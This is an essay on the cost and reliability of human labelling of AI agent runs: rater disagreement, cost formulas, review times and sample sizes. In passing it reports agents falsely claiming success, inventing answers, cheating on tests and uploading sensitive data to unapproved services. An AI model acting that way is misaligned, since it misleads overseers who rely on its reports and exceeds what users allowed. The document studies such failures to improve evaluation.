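Students with a similar background agreed much more on an easier question. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students in AI used a rubric to judge whether agents had fully completed their tasks. On the runs that two students labelled, they agreed 89.2–98.6% of the time, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. The raters' education almost certainly doesn't explain the gap. The easier question may not explain all of it, because the runs were different too.

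### Why do raters disagree?

Raters can disagree because they lack knowledge, miss evidence in a long record, or face a question with several defensible answers. One run from *LongRCA Bench* could cause disagreement for all three reasons. A user wanted a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returned lodging prices with no indication of whether they were per night. The agent responsible for lodging then recorded them as totals for two nights, including $317 for the flat it later chose. Prices are per night in TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, so the flat cost $634. Flights cost another $596, which brought the trip to $1,230 before food.

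Relevant expertise can prevent mistakes that come from missing knowledge. A rater who doesn't know the pricing rule will add $317 to $596, get $913 and find nothing wrong. An experienced travel agent wouldn't know how a benchmark defines its prices either, but a generalist could learn it from one sentence in the instructions.

Even a rater who knows the rule can overlook the error. The final itinerary, at step 220, lists the flat without a price, so the rater has to go back almost 150 steps to find the mistake. On the way, they will see one agent approve the budget and another correct an unrelated sum from $357 to $257, which makes it look as if somebody has checked the figures. An expert may have a better idea of where to look but still has the same number of steps to read.

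Raters can defend more than one step as the decisive error. The official label marks step 73, where the agent first recorded a nightly price as a two-night total. But that price was for a flat it didn't choose. It made the same mistake with the chosen flat's price at step 74, and the log contains no evidence that the second mistake depended on the first. A careful rater could therefore choose step 74. The difference hardly matters to a developer, because both steps come from the same output, but it counts as a disagreement about the exact step.

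It can be just as unclear who is responsible. In a coding run from the same benchmark, an agent reported success although a required configuration file was missing. The terminal passed this report on, so the log lists the terminal as the sender, at step 133. The official label names the agent that wrote the report as responsible. Another rater might follow the log and name the terminal, or name whichever agent later failed to notice the missing file. A software developer can recognise that the file was necessary, but raters need a labelling rule to decide who counts as responsible.

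Nobody has sorted the students' disagreements by cause, so it's unclear how many a better-qualified rater would have avoided. Other studies suggest that missed evidence and questions with no settled answer are both common causes of disagreement.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that human annotators miss errors. They hired outside annotators to judge 106 web runs, two per run. After seeing an automatic verifier's verdict and reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their initial verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures that the annotators had missed at first.

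However, the researchers had built the verifier themselves, and some annotators may have changed their minds because a confident explanation persuaded them. The annotators didn't always copy the verifier, since it had marked as failures about a third of the runs they still considered successful. The researchers could have tested how easily annotators were persuaded by showing some of them a false verdict with plausible reasons.

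The verifier's reasons also didn't clearly make the annotators agree more with each other. Their raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. With more "failure" verdicts, they would agree more often by chance.

Even carefully chosen experts can disagree on open questions. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited three people with professional experience of AI systems, after interviews and a trial on real logs. The three independently labelled every step of 289 logs and explained each error they marked. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed on which step caused the failure. In one example, an annotator who expected the agents to search the web first would blame them for starting with code, while another would accept it.

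In and colleagues treat such differences as legitimate points of view, but some may be oversights. Annotators have to give a reason when they mark a step but not when they leave one unmarked, so they may have considered an unmarked step acceptable or never noticed the problem.

### Are the agreed labels right?

Annotators may miss errors even when they agree. In *TRAIL*, by Deshpande and colleagues, humans labeled the faulty steps in 148 trajectories. In *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic debugging tool on these trajectories and counted any finding that matched no human label as a false positive. After what they call a manual review, they reported that a "significant portion" of these false positives were real errors that the annotators had not marked.

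This is weak evidence, because Kartik and colleagues don't say how many findings they reviewed, how many they confirmed, who reviewed them or how often the reviewers agreed. Kartik and colleagues also work for FutureAGI, which makes the tool.

Kartik and colleagues' examples vary in quality. In one run, the annotators recorded that an agent failed to call its search tool. AgentCompass flagged that the agent then invented its final answer, which would be a separate and serious error. In another run, an agent printed 1,000 characters of a file although the limit was 500. The annotators had marked this as a breach of instructions, and AgentCompass labelled the same error a security risk. Kartik and colleagues say that *TRAIL* has no category for security risks, so its annotators could not have chosen that label.

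The tool's overall quality scores for the trajectories correlated only moderately with the human scores (0.43 on one part of *TRAIL* and 0.41 on the other). Kartik and colleagues consider this desirable because their tool finds more errors than people do. But a high correlation would also have looked like a success, so neither result could have counted against the tool. A more convincing test would have independent developers review the tool's extra findings, mixed with human labels and invented errors, without knowing which were which.

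Rosset and colleagues had one of their experts reread 30 web runs that Lù and colleagues' raters had labelled as successes, and the expert judged 8 of them failures. In one run, the agent made a mistake that takes no specialist knowledge to see. It was asked to open the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it opened one that showed a phone screen.

With only 30 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also applied different rules. Rosset and colleagues count a run with an unrequested side effect as a failure, whereas Lù and colleagues labelled side effects separately from success. Some of the eight may therefore reflect different definitions. Nobody checked the single expert's verdicts against an independent ground truth.

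### What could work better than a higher qualification?

If many bad labels come from raters missing evidence and from unclear questions, then training raters, asking narrower questions or paying for a second reader may help a project more than hiring people with better credentials. The evidence for this is indirect, and each of these measures can fail.

**Training.** For *DigiData* (2025), a collection of runs by agents that operate phones, the researchers trained more than 100 contractors, who practised on other data and then had to pass a test based on runs the research team had already labelled. This seems sensible for phone tasks, where people mostly need to learn the rules and the habit of checking. In *LongRCA Bench*, students picked the same step in 24.7% of pairs during the trial round and 40.3% afterwards. Practice may explain part of the increase, but this wasn't a controlled test,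 because the runs were different.

Training raters on a team's own labels also teaches them to repeat the team's mistakes. A short course can't replace years of accounting experience. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified had passed a qualifying test, but they still missed flaws that later audits found.

In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers agreed more often on narrower questions. Both labelled the same 32 runs of agents that fix software by looking at its screens. They agreed on 100% of runs about whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour on screen, and on 87.5% about whether it had checked the screen again after its last edit. They agreed on only 46.9% about whether there was an implementation error or an incomplete repair, with a kappa of 0.24. The reviewers and runs were the same, so the difference must come from the questions.

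*ATBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Three graduate students who had done research on agent safety labelled 50 unsafe runs. On average, their answers matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for each of two questions, the source of the risk and the kind of harm. On how the agent had failed, two of the students matched the final labels only 70% and 60% of the time.

Breaking a question into smaller ones doesn't always help. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to medical questions, detailed instructions could improve a model judge's agreement with clinical experts on correctness, but broad instructions worked better for relevance. Somebody also has to know which narrow questions to ask. Anyone can check whether flights plus two nights at the nightly price cost more than $1,200, but someone must first notice that the price is per night.

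Two people are less likely than one to miss a line in a long record. In *OSReward* (2026), three annotators independently judged 1,128 runs and all agreed on 75% of them. The other 282 went to further review. This directs extra work to the runs where someone has probably made a mistake or the question is hard.

A second rater adds little when both lack the same knowledge. If a lay rater has a 95% chance of overlooking the accounting error in the software fee example, two such raters will both overlook it about 90% of the time, so a project that reviews only disagreements would rarely discover it. One accountant would be far more useful than two lay raters.

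The rule for combining two labels also matters. *DigiData* counts a run as a success only if both reviewers say so. Suppose each reviewer independently gets 10% of runs wrong, whether the agent succeeded or failed. Together they would pass only 1% of the failed runs but reject 19% of the successful ones. That may be acceptable for collecting good examples to train agents, but it would make an agent's measured success rate too low.

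When a question has several defensible answers, adding more readers only reveals the disagreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* requires annotators to agree unanimously, which produces a single label but can hide a reasonable objection. Instead, In and colleagues keep every annotator's answer and rank the steps by how many people marked them. A developer can immediately fix a step that all three annotators marked, then consider disputed questions, such as whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code.

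## How many hours and how much money does one reviewed trajectory take?

A second reader, a training course and an accountant all cost money. The cost of a labelled set is

total = n × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₖwₖ) + F

Here n is the number of trajectories, k is the number of times someone reads each one, h is the number of hours one reading takes, and w is the reader's hourly cost. F is the fixed cost of guidelines, training, software and management, which stays roughly the same however many trajectories a project labels.

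Suppose a company wants labels for 100 runs. A first reader needs 30 minutes per run at $30 an hour, and a more experienced second reader needs 20 minutes at $45 an hour. Each reading costs $15, so the labels cost $30 per run, or $3,000 in total. If the guidelines and training cost another $4,000, the total is $7,000, or $70 per run. For 1,000 runs, the total would be $34,000, or $34 per run. The readers do the same work on each run in both cases, so a price per run means little unless the number of runs is also given.

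Two adjustments make the formula more realistic. If only a fifth of the runs get a particular reading, the formula includes a fifth of that reading's cost. If a project discards some runs after labelling them, the total cost is divided among the runs it keeps. *LongRCA Bench* dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, which makes each remaining run about 5% more expensive.

Papers rarely report all these terms. All four labelling efforts described below report the time people spent, but only one reports their pay, and none puts a price on the fixed costs. Those costs can be considerable. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators first have to design criteria that suit the agent and add code that records what it does. Researchers who label runs themselves may also leave out their own salaries, which makes the labels look free.

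### Why the same labels can cost $13 or $38

Deshpande and colleagues report the time and pay for reviewing the 148 agent runs in *TRAIL*. In some runs, agents answered questions from the GAIA benchmark, which often require web research, and in the others an agent tried to fix software problems from SWE-bench.

Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging did the first reading. They labelled every faulty step and rated the whole run from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, planning and how well the agent followed instructions. This took an average of 30 minutes for a GAIA run and 40 minutes for a SWE-bench run.

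Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each. That brings the total to about 110 minutes for a GAIA run (30 + 4 × 20) and 120 minutes for a SWE-bench run (40 + 4 × 20).

The annotators received $12.66 per run. If this covered only the first reading, as seems likely, they earned about $25 an hour on GAIA runs and $19 an hour on SWE-bench runs. If it covered all five readings, they would have earned less than $7 an hour. Deshpande and colleagues don't say what the researchers who checked the labels earned.

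Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MAADBENCH* that the same labels cost $38 per run. They count an average of 35 minutes for the first reading and 20 minutes for each of the four rounds, and price all 115 minutes at $20 an hour. The $38 covers everyone's work at an assumed rate, whereas the $12.66 is what one group of people was paid. If labour does cost $20 an hour, a project that budgets $12.66 per run and checks its labels as thoroughly will run out of money after a third of the runs.

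Even $38 may be too low, because machine-learning researchers often earn much more than $20 an hour. The next table keeps the first reading at $12.66 and varies the hourly cost of the people who check the labels.

| Hourly cost of checking | Four rounds of checking (80 minutes) | Total per run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | $27 | $39 |
| $60 | $80 | $93 |
| $150 | $200 | $213 |

Checking has such a large effect because it takes most of the time. The reported averages imply about 276 person-hours for the 148 runs, and the four rounds of checking account for 197, or 71%.

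It is hard to tell whether those 197 hours were well spent. In 63 runs that the team reviewed to measure agreement, reviewers changed the labels of 62 steps (5.6% of the steps in SWE-bench runs and 5.3% in GAIA runs). If these runs went through the usual four rounds, checking took about 80 minutes per changed step.

Deshpande and colleagues interpret the low percentages as high agreement between annotators, but the checking may have mattered more than the percentages suggest, because most steps contain no error and annotators often have nothing to disagree about. In the full dataset, 575 of 1,987 steps have at least one error. At that rate, the reviewed runs would contain about 330 faulty steps, and the 62 changes equal nearly a fifth of that number.

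A third of the changes in the SWE-bench runs concerned "resource abuse", mainly calling the same tool over and over. Somebody has to decide how many calls are too many, so a clearer rule might have prevented some of these changes with little extra work. The paper doesn't report how many changes each round produced, so a project copying the procedure can't tell whether it could stop after the first or second round.

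Ma and colleagues made their estimate to compare *TRAIL* with their own benchmark, which they price at about $0 per run. Their software creates tasks with known answers, so it can label each step automatically. In the formula, this moves the cost from the readings to F, because someone still has to design the tasks and write the software. Their comparison also includes Silent Failures, a dataset in which an expert defines the expected course of action once for each request, and each request has about eight runs.

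### What does it cost to make three experts agree?

Zhang and colleagues needed much less time for their 184 failed runs. Their annotators looked for one decisive error in each run instead of listing every mistake. The work had three rounds.

1. Three experts on AI agents divided the runs equally, so each had about 61. For each run, they named the agent responsible and the decisive step, explained the mistake, and noted whether they were certain.
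2. All three discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded. A majority vote was not enough.
3. Each expert went through another expert's labels. If they found a problem, they discussed it and changed the label where necessary.

The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours reviewing the runs, for a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. At $20 an hour, Ma and colleagues estimate that each run cost $9.20 to review.

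The three experts shared out the runs in the first round, and the 84.3 hours are their combined total, so the price of $9.20 per run is correct for the reported hours. Ma and colleagues wrongly write that all three experts independently labelled every run and that each spent 27.5 minutes on it, which would bring a run to over 80 minutes and $27.50. Anyone who multiplied the price by three for this reason would overestimate the cost.

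The labour needed varies widely between runs. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain, which would be 9 to 18 runs for each expert. These runs take more labour because three people discuss them, so a ten-minute discussion takes half an hour of labour. If a fifth of all runs need such a discussion, the average rises by six minutes per run.

One expert also spent a quarter less time than the slowest of the three. That person may have worked faster, had easier runs or been less careful. The hours alone don't show which, so a project shouldn't assume that its fastest annotator offers the best value.

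A new project will probably need more than 27 minutes per run, for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues left out many long runs because they were so hard to annotate, and used only 30 randomly chosen GAIA questions for one of their agent systems. Second, the reported hours don't appear to include preparation. If each expert had spent eight hours on guidelines and practice, the average would rise to about 35 minutes per run.

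### Is it quicker to check errors that a model has found?

Some projects give people a list of suspected errors instead of asking them to find errors themselves. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to criticise the steps an agent took in customer-service conversations and in data-analysis tasks that involve writing code. Three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then classified each criticism as correct about both the error and the reason, correct about the error but badly explained, or aimed at a step that should not have been flagged.

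Assessing a customer-service run took about 20 minutes on average, and assessing a data-analysis run took about 30. All three annotators assessed the same 15 runs, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78. After that, only one person assessed each run, though a senior annotator periodically reviewed the work.

The dataset contains 225 different runs, 185 from customer service and 40 from data analysis. At the reported averages, reading each once would take about 82 hours. Having two more people assess the first 15 would add 10 to 15 hours. Neither number includes the senior annotator's reviews or the training, in which the annotators studied the guidelines, practised on sample runs and discussed the results as a group.

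A 20-minute reading is as long as one round of checking in *TRAIL*, where people also worked from existing labels. Understanding a run of this kind well enough to judge someone else's label may take about that long, even when the label marks the right place. This is little more than a guess, since it is based on only two projects.

The labels made in those 20 minutes are also of a different kind. The data scientists assessed only the steps that a judge had flagged, and they never saw runs in which the judges had flagged nothing. Their labels can therefore show how often a judge's criticisms are right, but not how many errors it missed. To count missed errors, a person has to read the unflagged steps too, which is closer to the first reading in *TRAIL*.

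In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) spread human work over even more steps while training an agent to answer questions from databases and do office tasks. The annotators, AI researchers on the team, read some of the failed runs, described each type of mistake and wrote a hint about how to avoid it. A language model then searched for the same mistakes in other runs.

The researchers wrote 56 of these corrective hints in about 18 hours, an average of 19 minutes each. This includes the time to revise unsatisfactory hints or search instructions, but assumes that the person already knows the kind of task. The hints applied to 263 faulty steps, so each step took about four minutes of human time. That is quick, but the model did much of the searching, so these are not human labels in the same sense as the others. The method would also save little time if the same mistakes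 did not recur across runs.

### Why do the times differ so much?

The next table lists the times and what each would cost at $20 an hour. Using the same rate for all of them makes the amounts comparable, but most of these people earned a different rate.

| Study and type of run | What people did | Who did it | Readings per run | Time | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Deshpande and colleagues, web research | Recorded every error | Annotators with software experience, then machine-learning researchers | 5 | 110 min | $37 |
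| Deshpande and colleagues, software repair | Recorded every error | The same two groups | 5 | 120 min | $40 |
| Zhang and colleagues, failed runs | Found the decisive error | Experts on AI agents | 2, plus discussion of uncertain labels | 27 min | $9 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, customer service | Assessed errors flagged by a model | Data scientists | 1 | 20 min | $7 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, data analysis | Assessed errors flagged by a model | Data scientists | 1 | 30 min | $10 |
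| Alakuijala and colleagues, databases and office tasks | Described a type of mistake and wrote a hint | AI researchers | Some failed runs only | 19 min per hint | $6 per hint |

Much of the spread in time per run comes from the number of readings. The longest time in the table is six times the shortest, but the first reading in *TRAIL* took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the single reading in *Counsel*. A project can therefore control much of its cost by deciding how many people read each run.

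Review time grows more slowly than the number of steps in a run. In *TRAIL*, the software-repair runs (SWE-bench) average about 33 steps and the web-research runs (GAIA) about 8, yet the first reading of a software-repair run took only a third longer. That is 1.2 minutes per step for software repair and 3.6 minutes for web research. Perhaps many software-repair steps are routine, such as listing files, and a person with software experience can read them quickly.

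The annotators can't have read everything. The average SWE-bench record in *TRAIL* contains about 617,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute, it would take about 31 hours to read. Much of the record is probably formatting and repetition, because such logs often repeat the earlier conversation at every step, but a reader with 40 minutes still has to skip some of it. The time per run therefore depends partly on how much a project is willing to let annotators miss.

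Record length could still matter a lot for some agents. Zhou and colleagues collected runs from 20 agents, and the average length ranged from 34 events for a simple question-answering agent to more than 350 for one that writes software. A review budget based on the first agent would probably be far too small for the second.

More detailed labels take longer but provide more information. *TRAIL* contains 841 errors, almost six per run, so each recorded error took about 20 minutes of labour, including checking. Zhang and colleagues needed 27 minutes for their one error per run. Whether time per run or time per error is the more useful comparison depends on whether a project needs many runs or many examples of errors.

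Some checks also require people to look outside the record. Deshpande and colleagues told their annotators not to do this and acknowledge that it would have taken more time. Zhang and colleagues expected their experts to visit the websites an agent had used, but still reported a much lower total. The projects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how long the visits took.

The times in the table are also a poor guide to the cases where expertise matters most. None of them includes replaying shell commands on a copy of the system, asking a maintainer whether a patch fits the project, or comparing a payment with a bank statement. The nearest figure for professional work is GDPval's 109 minutes per review, but those reviews covered finished documents, not an agent's steps.

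None of these projects had raters judge only whether a run succeeded. That judgment should take much less than 20 minutes for a simple phone task, where the rater can watch a short video and check the final screen.

### Does it take longer to judge a coding run than to do the task?

Pisupati and colleagues write that an experienced software engineer would need about an hour to do a SWE-bench task, while human annotators need about two hours to label an agent's attempt at one. If so, it would be cheaper to have the engineer do the task than to have annotators label the agent's attempt.

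The two-hour figure comes from *TRAIL*, but those 120 minutes are the total for five readings, and the first reader needed only 40 minutes. Comparing the total with an hour of programming counts the time spent checking the annotator's work but leaves out the time needed to check the engineer's. It would be fairer to compare 40 minutes of labelling with an hour of programming, or the two hours with an hour of programming plus four reviews of the result.

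Deshpande and colleagues also set up the runs in *TRAIL* to produce plenty of errors to study by limiting the length of the agent's output and instructing it to explore. Annotators might need less time for an ordinary run with fewer errors to record.

However, 40 minutes may not be enough to judge whether the software now works. The annotators marked errors in the agent's steps using only the record of those steps. To judge the patch, someone may have to run tests or read other parts of the program, as the researchers who examined the SymPy patch did.

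At worst, the reader has to solve the problem before they can judge the agent's solution. With the times above, they would need an hour to do the task and 40 minutes to read the run, or about 100 minutes in total, so labelling would take longer than doing the task even with a single reader. Readers are most likely to have to do this when there is no reference solution and the agent's answer looks plausible. But one person's solution can also help to judge every other attempt at the same task, which would spread the extra hour over more runs.

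### What would 500 trajectories cost?

Pay is harder to estimate than time. The annotators of *TRAIL* earned roughly $19 to $25 an hour if their fee covered only the first reading, and the $20 rate in *MAADBENCH* is an assumption. Neither figure is a going rate for crowd workers or shows what a software maintainer or an accountant would charge. The next table therefore uses two illustrative rates, $20 an hour, which is close to the pay in *TRAIL*, and $150 an hour, which represents what a senior professional would charge.

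| Person-hours per run | Total hours for 500 runs | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 250 | $5,000 | $37,500 |
| 1 | 500 | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 |

The last row is roughly the amount of work in *TRAIL*. One person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks to finish it.

The most expensive option costs 30 times as much as the cheapest, because the reviewer's pay rate is 7.5 times as high and the review takes 4 times as long. Pay and time tend to rise together because the runs that need a specialist are often the ones that take longest to judge.

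A project can pay different rates for different readings of the same run. If someone who earns $20 an hour spends an hour on each of the 500 runs and a professional at $150 an hour spends another hour checking each one, the total is $85,000. The $10,000 spent on the first reading buys very little if the professional has to start again from the beginning instead of working from the first reader's notes.

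Fixed costs matter most when the readings are cheap. Suppose the guidelines, training and management cost $10,000. This adds 50% to a project that spends $20,000 on readings, but about 7% to one that spends $150,000. A project with expensive experts can therefore afford careful preparation, especially if clearer instructions save them time. If better guidelines cut a two-hour reading by ten minutes, they would save $12,500 over 500 runs at $150 an hour.

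The hourly cost in the formula should be what the project pays, which can be more than the reader receives. An employer may also have to pay taxes and benefits, and a recruiting agency charges a fee. Deshpande and colleagues report what annotators received, so the project may have paid more.

The payment method could also affect the labels. A flat fee per run fixes a project's spending in advance, but annotators earn less per hour on longer runs, as they did in *TRAIL*. This gives them a reason to hurry through the runs where errors are easiest to miss. Hourly pay removes that reason, but the project pays more if the work takes longer than expected. Nothing in *TRAIL* indicates that its annotators hurried, and the four rounds of checking would have caught at least some of the resulting mistakes.

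A project may also have to pay for new labels later. Ma and colleagues argue that recorded runs go out of date because new language models make different mistakes. At two hours per run and $150 an hour, labelling 500 new runs twice a year would cost $300,000 a year. The project could reuse its guidelines and software, but the readers would still have to go through every new run.

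## How does the cost limit the size of labelled sets, and what can a small set show?

With 300 hours of labour, a project can label 150 trajectories at two hours each, or 1,200 at 15 minutes each. If cost determines the size of labelled sets, sets with detailed labels should be smaller than sets with a simple verdict on each run. The published sets only partly fit this pattern. The table includes RootSE, a set of coding runs that *LongRCA Bench* lists for comparison.

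| Labelled set | Runs with human labels | What people recorded for each run |
|---|---:|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 | Success or failure, from 2–4 readers |
| *OSReward* | 1,128 | A verdict on the run, from 3 readers |
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 | Success, side effects and repetition (yes or no) |
| RootSE | 102 | The decisive step |
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | The agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason |
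| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 | The component responsible and the step |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | The role responsible, the root-cause step and the reason |
| *TRAIL* | 148 | Every error, with its type, evidence and impact |
| In and colleagues | 289 | A label for every step, from 3 readers |
| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 | Three key steps and the type of failure |
| Li and colleagues | 3,326 | The stage of every step, and which steps were mistaken or redundant |

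The three sets with verdicts on whole runs each have more than 900 runs. Of the eight sets with labels on steps, five have fewer than 300 runs. But the other three have more than 1,100, and the largest set in the table has a label on every step.

Those three projects all saved labour or avoided paying for it separately. Li and colleagues did the labelling themselves, with one person reading all 15 runs of a task. In *Failure as a Process*, people corrected a model's draft. The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* did it as part of their research group's work, and most runs had only one reader.

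Comparing sets by their number of runs also overstates the differences in effort. *LongRCA Bench* has almost eight times as many runs as *TRAIL*. Its students submitted 1,343 labels in the main round, typically after 30 to 40 minutes each, or about 780 hours in total. That is less than three times the 276 hours for *TRAIL*, although the 780 hours exclude the trial round and the experts' checks.

Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that price affects the size of labelled sets. They ranked five sets by what it would cost to label one run again. *TRAIL* was the most expensive and is the smallest, followed by Zhang and colleagues' set. The three cheaper sets have between 1,642 and 5,169 runs. But one of those three used a language model to help label runs, and in another an expert defined the correct behaviour once per request instead of once per run. People probably read less of each run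 in these sets, so the sets don't show that a project can buy thousands of careful readings cheaply.

### When do researchers say that labelling was the limit?

Zhang and colleagues are the most explicit that the difficulty of labelling limited their set. They left out long runs from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that can use a browser and read local files, because those runs were too hard to annotate.

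Leaving them out probably made the set easier as well as smaller. Its runs average 22 steps, compared with 156 in *LongRCA Bench*. Five automatic methods found the exact decisive step in 30.4–36.4% of Zhang and colleagues' runs, but in only 2.8–13.2% of those in *LongRCA Bench*. The two sets also differ in tasks and in what counts as a step, so length may explain only part of the gap. Still, someone who tested a method only on the smaller set could easily overestimate how well it handles long runs.

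Other researchers describe the cost of human labelling without saying how it affected the size of their labelled sets. Lù and colleagues call human evaluation slow and expensive to extend to many agents. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that it had too many runs to read them all for cheating, so it used language models to search them (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

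Some large datasets have human labels for only a small sample, so their total size can greatly overstate the number of human-labelled runs. *LongRCA Bench* lists HORIZON, where people reviewed 40 of 1,995 runs, and Who&When Pro, where they reviewed 100 of 12,326, or less than 1%. The errors in Who&When Pro were planted, so people weren't needed to find them.

### What can 148 runs show?

Suppose a project picks n runs at random from those it cares about, and raters find that a share p of them succeeded. The 95% margin of error is

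1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error for a success rate is largest when the rate is 50%. With 148 runs, that margin is 8.1 percentage points, so a measured rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate from about 42% to 58%. With 1,302 runs, the margin is 2.7 points.

Rare faults need a different calculation, because raters may not find any. If the true rate is p, the chance that n runs contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If raters find no rule breach in 148 runs, the true rate could still be about 2%.

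Serious faults can be much rarer than that. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI measured how often its model GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. This happened in 0.251% of coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, or about one in 400.

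| Runs | Margin for a rate near 50% | Highest plausible rate if raters find no fault | Chance of seeing no case of a one-in-400 fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 3.0% | 78% |
| 148 | 8.1 points | 2.0% | 69% |
| 931 | 3.2 points | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1,302 | 2.7 points | 0.2% | 4% |

A project would need about 1,200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such fault. To estimate the rate to within half its value, it would need about 6,100 runs, which would take more than 3,000 hours at 30 minutes per run.

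These calculations assume that every label is right. If raters wrongly flag 1% of harmless runs, a set of 1,302 runs would contain about 13 false alarms and three real faults. A second reading of the flagged runs would remove most of the false alarms at little cost. Overlooked faults are harder to correct because nobody knows which runs to read again. If raters miss 30% of real faults, finding none in 148 runs rules out only rates above about 2.9%.

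Comparisons between agents need more runs too. If raters label 148 runs from each of two agents, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 11 points. The *LongRCA Bench* team tested which parts of its method for finding root causes mattered by removing one part at a time and running the method on 200 labelled runs. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 6 points, but a test of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 9 to 10 points. None of the four results was statistically significant, and the team rightly says this doesn't show that the parts made no difference.

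Results for subgroups are even less certain. On all of *LongRCA Bench*, the same method found the exact step in 38.3% of runs from SWE-bench Pro and 25.0% of those from another benchmark, VitaBench. In the 200-run subset, which has 40 runs from each, it scored 32.5% on both because the sample was too small to show the 13-point gap.

### Why do repeated runs of one task count for less?

The margins above also assume that the runs are independent, but many sets contain several runs of the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each model six times on every task. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For the tasks with consistent results, the last five runs added almost nothing to the first.

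If N runs include m runs of each task, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ is the correlation between results on the same task, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same result). If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ would be about 2/3. Six runs on each of 100 such tasks would then be worth only about 140 runs on different tasks, although raters would have to read all 600.

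Lù and colleagues' 1,302 runs come from 351 tasks. If all agents got the same result on any given task, the set would contain only 351 separate results, and the margin of error would be 5.2 points instead of 2.7. The real margin is between the two, probably not at the upper end, because the runs of each task come from different models.

Wang and colleagues, who have 931 runs of 289 tasks, use a task-cluster bootstrap to account for possible similarities between runs of the same task. They repeatedly draw whole tasks at random, each with all its runs, and recalculate the result to see how much it varies. This needs no extra labels, so any project with repeated tasks can do it.

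Repeated tasks can still be a good use of money. They save raters time, and when several agents attempt the same tasks, comparisons between them are more precise because no agent gets an easier selection. But a project that wants to know how well one agent handles a broad range of work will usually learn more from new tasks.

### Is it better to read more runs once or fewer runs several times?

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 30%, and each rater independently mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 runs, a single rater would pass 7 of the 70 failures and reject 3 of the 30 successes, giving a measured success rate of 34%. Labelling more runs would not remove this bias.

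If three people read each run and the majority decides its label, only 2.8% of the labels are wrong and the average result is 31%. But the same budget covers only a third as many runs. The typical error in the next table combines the bias from wrong labels with the variation due to chance.

| Budget | Plan | Average measured rate | Typical error |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 150 readings | 150 runs, one reader each | 34% | 5.6 points |
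| 150 readings | 50 runs, three readers each | 31% | 6.6 points |
| 600 readings | 600 runs, one reader each | 34% | 4.4 points |
| 600 readings | 200 runs, three readers each | 31% | 3.5 points |

With the small budget, chance is the bigger problem, so it is better to read more runs, but the bias matters more with the large budget, so it is better to have three readers for each run. In this example, the two plans are equally good at about 280 readings. The advantage of three readers would shrink if they tended to make the same mistakes.

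Single readings are the better way to compare two agents at any budget in this example. A true gap of 10 points would look like 8 on average with one reader and 9.4 with three, but using one reader allows three times as many runs, and the drop in chance variation more than makes up for the smaller apparent gap. This only works if raters make mistakes equally often for both agents. If one agent writes more convincing reports of work it hasn't done, raters may pass more of its failures, and extra runs won't correct that.

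Several readings are more useful when the labels will be used as an answer key for model judges. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge will seem right only 90% of the time. With three readers and the error rates above, a perfect judge would score about 97%.

A project can also mix the two plans. With 600 readings, one person could read 500 runs and another could reread 100 of them. If the two disagree on 18 of the 100, and their mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, each is wrong about 10% of the time. The project can then correct the measured 34% to (0.34 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20), or 30%. With only 100 runs read twice, the disagreement rate is uncertain, and that uncertainty alone means the corrected result could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 32%. The correction also fails if both readers overlook the same faults.

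### How far can one labelling rule move a result?

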